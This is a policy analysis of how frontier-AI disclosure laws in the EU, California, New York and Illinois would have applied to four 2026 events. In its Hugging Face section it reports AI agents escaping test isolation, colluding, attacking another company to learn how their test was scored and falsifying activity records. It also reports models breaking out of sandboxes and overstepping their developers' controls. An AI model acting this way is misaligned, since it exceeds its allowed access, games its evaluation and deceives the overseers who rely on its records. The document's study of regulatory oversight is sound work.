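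The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that, starting a year later, large developers will need an annual audit by an independent firm with access to all the material it reasonably needs. This is the Act's most useful provision for detecting bad summaries, because the auditor could compare an assessment with the summary the company filed. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment may not depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

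The same companies will probably file similar summaries in all three states, so an Illinois audit could expose a misleading filing in California or New York. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, so officials in those states would see at least part of it.

### When federal law displaces state law

Pre-emption means that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. Congress can state this expressly, or courts can infer it, for example when a company cannot obey both laws.

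SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but this adds little because the US Constitution already has that effect. Under a neighbouring clause, which could matter more, SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a defence contract forbade a company to reveal anything about a model's abilities, the company could argue that it had to leave the model out of its summary. New York's Act has no such clause.

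#### Federal reporting in place of state reporting

Both states let a developer report critical safety incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's, if state officials have designated that standard as equivalent or stricter. In California, a developer that declares it will do this counts as complying with section 22757.13. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in section 22757.12, so it appears to still apply.

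Section 22757.13 also mentions the summaries, and a company could point to that, but the passage tells Cal OES to set up a way to receive them and does not impose the duty to send them. New York's wording leaves less room for argument because it names only the subdivision on incidents. New York also requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports, whereas a developer could satisfy California by meeting a federal standard without sending Cal OES anything.

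The Illinois provision may be broader. Latham & Watkins describes it as covering compliance with the Act generally, so a sufficiently demanding federal law might replace the summaries there too.

#### Federal moves against state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes several steps:

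- In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

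EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law this way. That is largely right, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute and courts do not have to accept an agency's policy statement. The task force can still sue, but it needs a federal statute or a constitutional argument to win.

However, a state may back down before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

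Congress has the clearest power to displace the state laws but had not used it by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Internal-use summaries probably count as risk transparency. California could argue that its duty is not "new" because it has applied since January 2026.

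The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, including California's Unfair Competition Law. But if Congress displaced SB 53, a missing summary would no longer be an unlawful practice that the Attorney General could sue over.

In November, Trahan proposed a federal "floor" instead, which would leave more protective state laws in place. It is unclear whether California's summary requirement would survive. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers access to a company's records, which is stricter than requiring an unverified summary. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find California's weaker and set it aside, but the summary requirement could survive as an additional protection if the court compared them duty by duty.

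## What the laws would have shown in four cases from 2026

Four events of 2026 allow a comparison between what the three laws required and what companies disclosed by choice. They are the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, the July break-in at Hugging Face, a set of mathematical results dated 4 December, and a warning about cryptography issued the next day. New York's duties had not begun, so for that state the comparison covers what they would have required if they had applied all year. Filings are confidential, so outsiders can only use the wording of the laws and the public dates to infer what a government received.

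### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

In January 2026, before any of these events, Kwon and Casper described three gaps that could leave an internal model without oversight. They traced the gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the danger comes from outside users.

One gap is unclear scope. The EU's phrase "placing on the market" leaves unclear whether internal use triggers the rule, and the two state laws use "extensively" in their trigger without defining it.

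Another problem is that checks happen at fixed dates while internal models keep changing. Customers need a released model to stay fairly stable, but a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. The EU's Code of Practice ties reassessment to material changes in a model rather than to fixed dates, but the company decides which changes are material.

The remaining gap is that regulators cannot know what to ask for. They normally establish that a rule covers a company before demanding information from it. With an internal model, they cannot yet demand the facts that would establish coverage, such as the training compute and what staff use the model for. New York's register helps by identifying the companies, though not their models.

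### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model and published a long system card. Citing the model's hacking ability, it limited access to selected organisations, which could use the model to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend.

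The EU notice was probably due long before February. Mythos Preview almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and in June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general release. If Anthropic had planned a European release from the start, the notice was due around the start of pre-training under the Commission's guidelines. The AI Office may therefore have known for months that a large model was coming, but an estimate of compute would not have shown that the model could break into computers. The Model Report, which would describe that ability, was due when the model reached the EU market. That was 7 April if any partner had access in the EU, and later if none did.

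In California, the first quarterly summaries of risk from internal use were presumably due by 31 March. By then Anthropic's staff had used the model for 35 days, and Anthropic announced it a week later. If Anthropic filed quarterly and had assessed the risk, Cal OES may have received a summary covering the model before the public knew about it. New York would have received the same summary if the model had a link to the state.

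This depended on when staff happened to start using the model. If they had started on 1 April and used it for the same six weeks before partners received it, partners would have had it on 13 May, before the next summary was due on 30 June.

The summary might also have left out the most important risk, which was what outsiders might do with the model. Anthropic restricted access because of that risk, but the summary covers only catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic could have accurately reported that its staff and monitoring kept the internal risk low without explaining why it was unwilling to sell the model.

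The state laws would have required Anthropic to tell the public about Mythos Preview even if it had preferred to say nothing. The partners were third parties, so both states required a transparency report by 7 April, unless the preview counted mainly as an evaluation. The system card could serve as that report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest independent account of the July attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July OpenAI began testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

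OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype "not intended for release". GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The US government approved the broad launch of the GPT-5.6 generation on 8 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its part days later. OpenAI gave more details in a conference presentation on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR published its analysis, written with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, the same day. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and it could redact non-public information. METR states that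 OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report notes otherwise.

#### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York require developers to report the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
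3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

California law requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York law allows 72 hours, which can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot easily postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. In both states, a developer that finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

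If OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and the attack was reportable, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. The report could have been very short, since the states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and a statement of whether it involved internal use.

#### Whether the attack qualified

No death or injury is known to have resulted from the attack, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. That is a serious breach, but nothing suggests damage near the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. The remaining kind of incident is deception of the developer, for which the evidence is mixed.

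| Part of the definition | Reasons to think the attack met it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques | Agents researched how to falsify records of their own activity, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages | All the falsification METR saw was small in scale |
| Used against the developer's controls or monitoring | OpenAI's staff would rely on the same records to check what agents had done | The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer |
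| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking, not deception | The behaviour arose during an evaluation, and OpenAI had switched off the usual safety filters |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked another company for about two and a half days without human direction | The known damage was limited |

The main difficulty is what the agents were trying to fool. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of METR's report cites its finding that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans". Fooling a scorer doesn't subvert the developer's monitoring if the scorer only marks a test, but this distinction is less convincing if developers also use automated scoring to decide whether a model is safe.

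The exclusion for evaluations is a weaker reason to treat the attack as outside the law. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. The exclusion better fits a test of Mythos that KQED also describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for, so the exclusion may not cover everything it did.

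California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its evidence on the falsified records 16 days later, and the office did not change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the state does not intend SB 53 to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

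That is probably the better reading of the July attack, though it is less clear than the official statements suggest. Another incident may fit the definition better. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An attack on the developer's systems is much closer to subverting its controls, although it would still have to involve deception. METR could not settle this because its investigation did not cover that incident.

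An incident report would not have informed the public directly, because these reports are exempt from public-records requests and the first anonymised annual report is not due until January 2027.

#### What the EU could have expected

The serious-incident rules in the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, cover "serious cybersecurity breaches" even if no one was hurt. Kwon and Casper point out that the rules apply throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it. A company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in such a breach. An attack that accessed another company's customer data plausibly qualifies.

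OpenAI could object that the AI Act does not cover a research prototype it never meant to release. That argument is harder for GPT-5.6 Sol if the model was on the EU market in July, since the company would clearly have been its provider. OpenAI might answer that the copy it was testing lacked the usual filters and so was not the product it sold. That answer is weaker because the Commission treats later versions of a model as the same model. It is not public whether OpenAI sent a report.

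#### Whether a summary could have warned anyone

Quarterly internal-use summaries were due on 30 June, a week before the test began. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. A June summary could therefore have contained a warning if OpenAI had assessed what that activity meant.

The company might have had grounds to leave this out, because the agents were taking part in a test, and a company could classify testing as development rather than internal use. Kwon and Casper describe this gap in scope, although their examples mostly concern models doing useful work for the company that developed them.

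The attack also showed that a company may not know what its own models are doing. None of their three gaps covers this problem, because all three assume that the company knows and the regulator does not. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, even honest daily summaries would not have revealed the loss of control before then.

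#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

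The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. But the state does not have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident. The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations.

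According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state learned the total, which SB 53 had not brought to light, because the Hugging Face attack had given it a reason to investigate. This supports Kwon and Casper's point about knowing what to ask for. The California Attorney General alleges that even during the investigation, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of the incidents.

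Anthropic and Meta voluntarily disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 would probably have allowed them to stay silent, and it is impossible to tell how many other incidents companies have not disclosed.

### The model behind the mathematical results

An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. It constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Outsiders know about the model because OpenAI published the model's results.

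None of the three laws required OpenAI to publish the results or to describe the ability behind them. OpenAI did not deploy the model by publishing the papers, because readers receive the model's output but cannot use the model. A proof in topology is also neither a catastrophic risk nor a critical safety incident.

Whether OpenAI had to tell a government that the model existed depends on facts that are not public. OpenAI had to notify the EU if the model came from a new pre-training run above 10^25 FLOP and the company planned to release it in Europe. If OpenAI built the model on a base model it had already reported, it did not have to send a new notice. If it never planned a release, the answer depends on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market, which Pistillo calls an open question.

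The AI Act's exemption for purely scientific models would not apply if OpenAI's engineers also used the model to write code.

It is also unclear whether the state laws cover the model. Under those laws, a frontier model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only to write proofs might not qualify, however much computing power its training took. If the model is general, OpenAI owes both states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use. On a quarterly schedule, a summary would be due on 31 December, almost four weeks after the date on the papers. It could cover the model's risks without mentioning mathematics.

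A model that can settle such a problem may also be unusually good at other research, including the design of its successor. This is only an inference, but a regulator might want to investigate it. No filing under the three laws would necessarily have prompted a regulator to do so.

Companies have much less reason to announce an alarming ability than a mathematical success like OpenAI's, but some do. In August, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, then unreleased, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own and that the company had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). As with the mathematical success, the three laws did not require OpenAI to announce this publicly before release.

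### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they say the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

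The government probably knew about the discovery by 2 December, when the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to those newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

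None of the three laws required this warning. The EU notice mainly concerns compute. The Model Report has a section on discoveries that change risk more widely, where this one would fit well, but the report is not due until a model reaches the EU market. The state transparency reports are also due only at release. Finding the weakness was not a critical safety incident because, as far as is known, nobody was harmed and no model deceived its developer. The reporting page for Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center has no separate category for a dangerous discovery.

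A summary might have covered part of the danger. Suppose a company assessed the risk that its model would escape from a test, as OpenAI's agents had in July, and use the weakness to steal more than $1 billion. The company would owe both states a summary of that assessment, because the list of catastrophic conduct includes theft by a model without human oversight. But it could plausibly leave out the risk that a criminal would learn the method and commit the theft, because the thief would then be a person. That second risk may well be greater.

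The summary could also have arrived too late and gone to the wrong office. The next quarterly date after the announcement is 31 December. Cal OES has no clear authority to pass a summary to the National Security Agency, which is much better placed to act on it. New York's office could pass it on, but would first have to recognise what it had received.

Keeping the details from the public was sensible, because publishing the methods before anyone had replaced the algorithms would have helped attackers. The laws were weak here because they did not entitle any government to a prompt warning. The companies had a practical reason to keep the federal government informed, since the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But the EU and the two states could not count on being told.

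### Whether the laws were meant to reveal capabilities

A defender of the laws could object that legislators wanted to check how companies manage severe risks, not to make companies announce new abilities, so these cases hold the laws to the wrong standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 supports this view. It describes the bill as simply asking developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks.

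The objection is right about the mathematics. A duty to report every impressive result would overwhelm a small office with papers unrelated to safety, and companies have good reason to publish such results anyway.

The objection is less convincing for the Hugging Face attack, because losing control of hundreds of agents is itself a failure of risk management. SB 53's stated aims are also broader than the objection implies. The California Legislature found a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems. It wanted incident reports to help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. New York's findings use similar words. By that standard, the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow, because it mostly requires the injury that a warning should help to prevent.

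A broader definition need not overwhelm officials. If OpenAI had reported all of its roughly 80 losses of control, and all had occurred within one year, Cal OES would have received fewer than two reports a week. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July attack. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

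It is also hard in practice to judge how well the law achieves even its own aims. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The cases and the laws compared

The table assumes that New York's Act was in force and that each model had a link to the state. "Arguable" means the answer depends on disputed wording or facts that are not public. Every entry is an inference except Cal OES's stated position on the Hugging Face attack.

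| What happened | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Would the public have learned of it through these laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview from 24 February | Notice probably required, well before that date | Summary required if Anthropic had assessed the risk | Same as California | No |
| Partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April | Model Report arguable; it depends on where partners had access | Transparency report probably required | Transparency report probably required | Yes, on the day of deployment |
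| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Serious-incident report arguable | Incident report not required, according to Cal OES; arguable under the deception clause | Incident report arguable, under the same definition | No |
| An internal OpenAI model produced the results of 4 December | Results: not required. Notice of the model: arguable | Results: not required. Summary of risk: arguable | Same as California | No |
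| Unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography | Warning not required | Warning not required; a mention in a later summary is arguable | Same as California | No |
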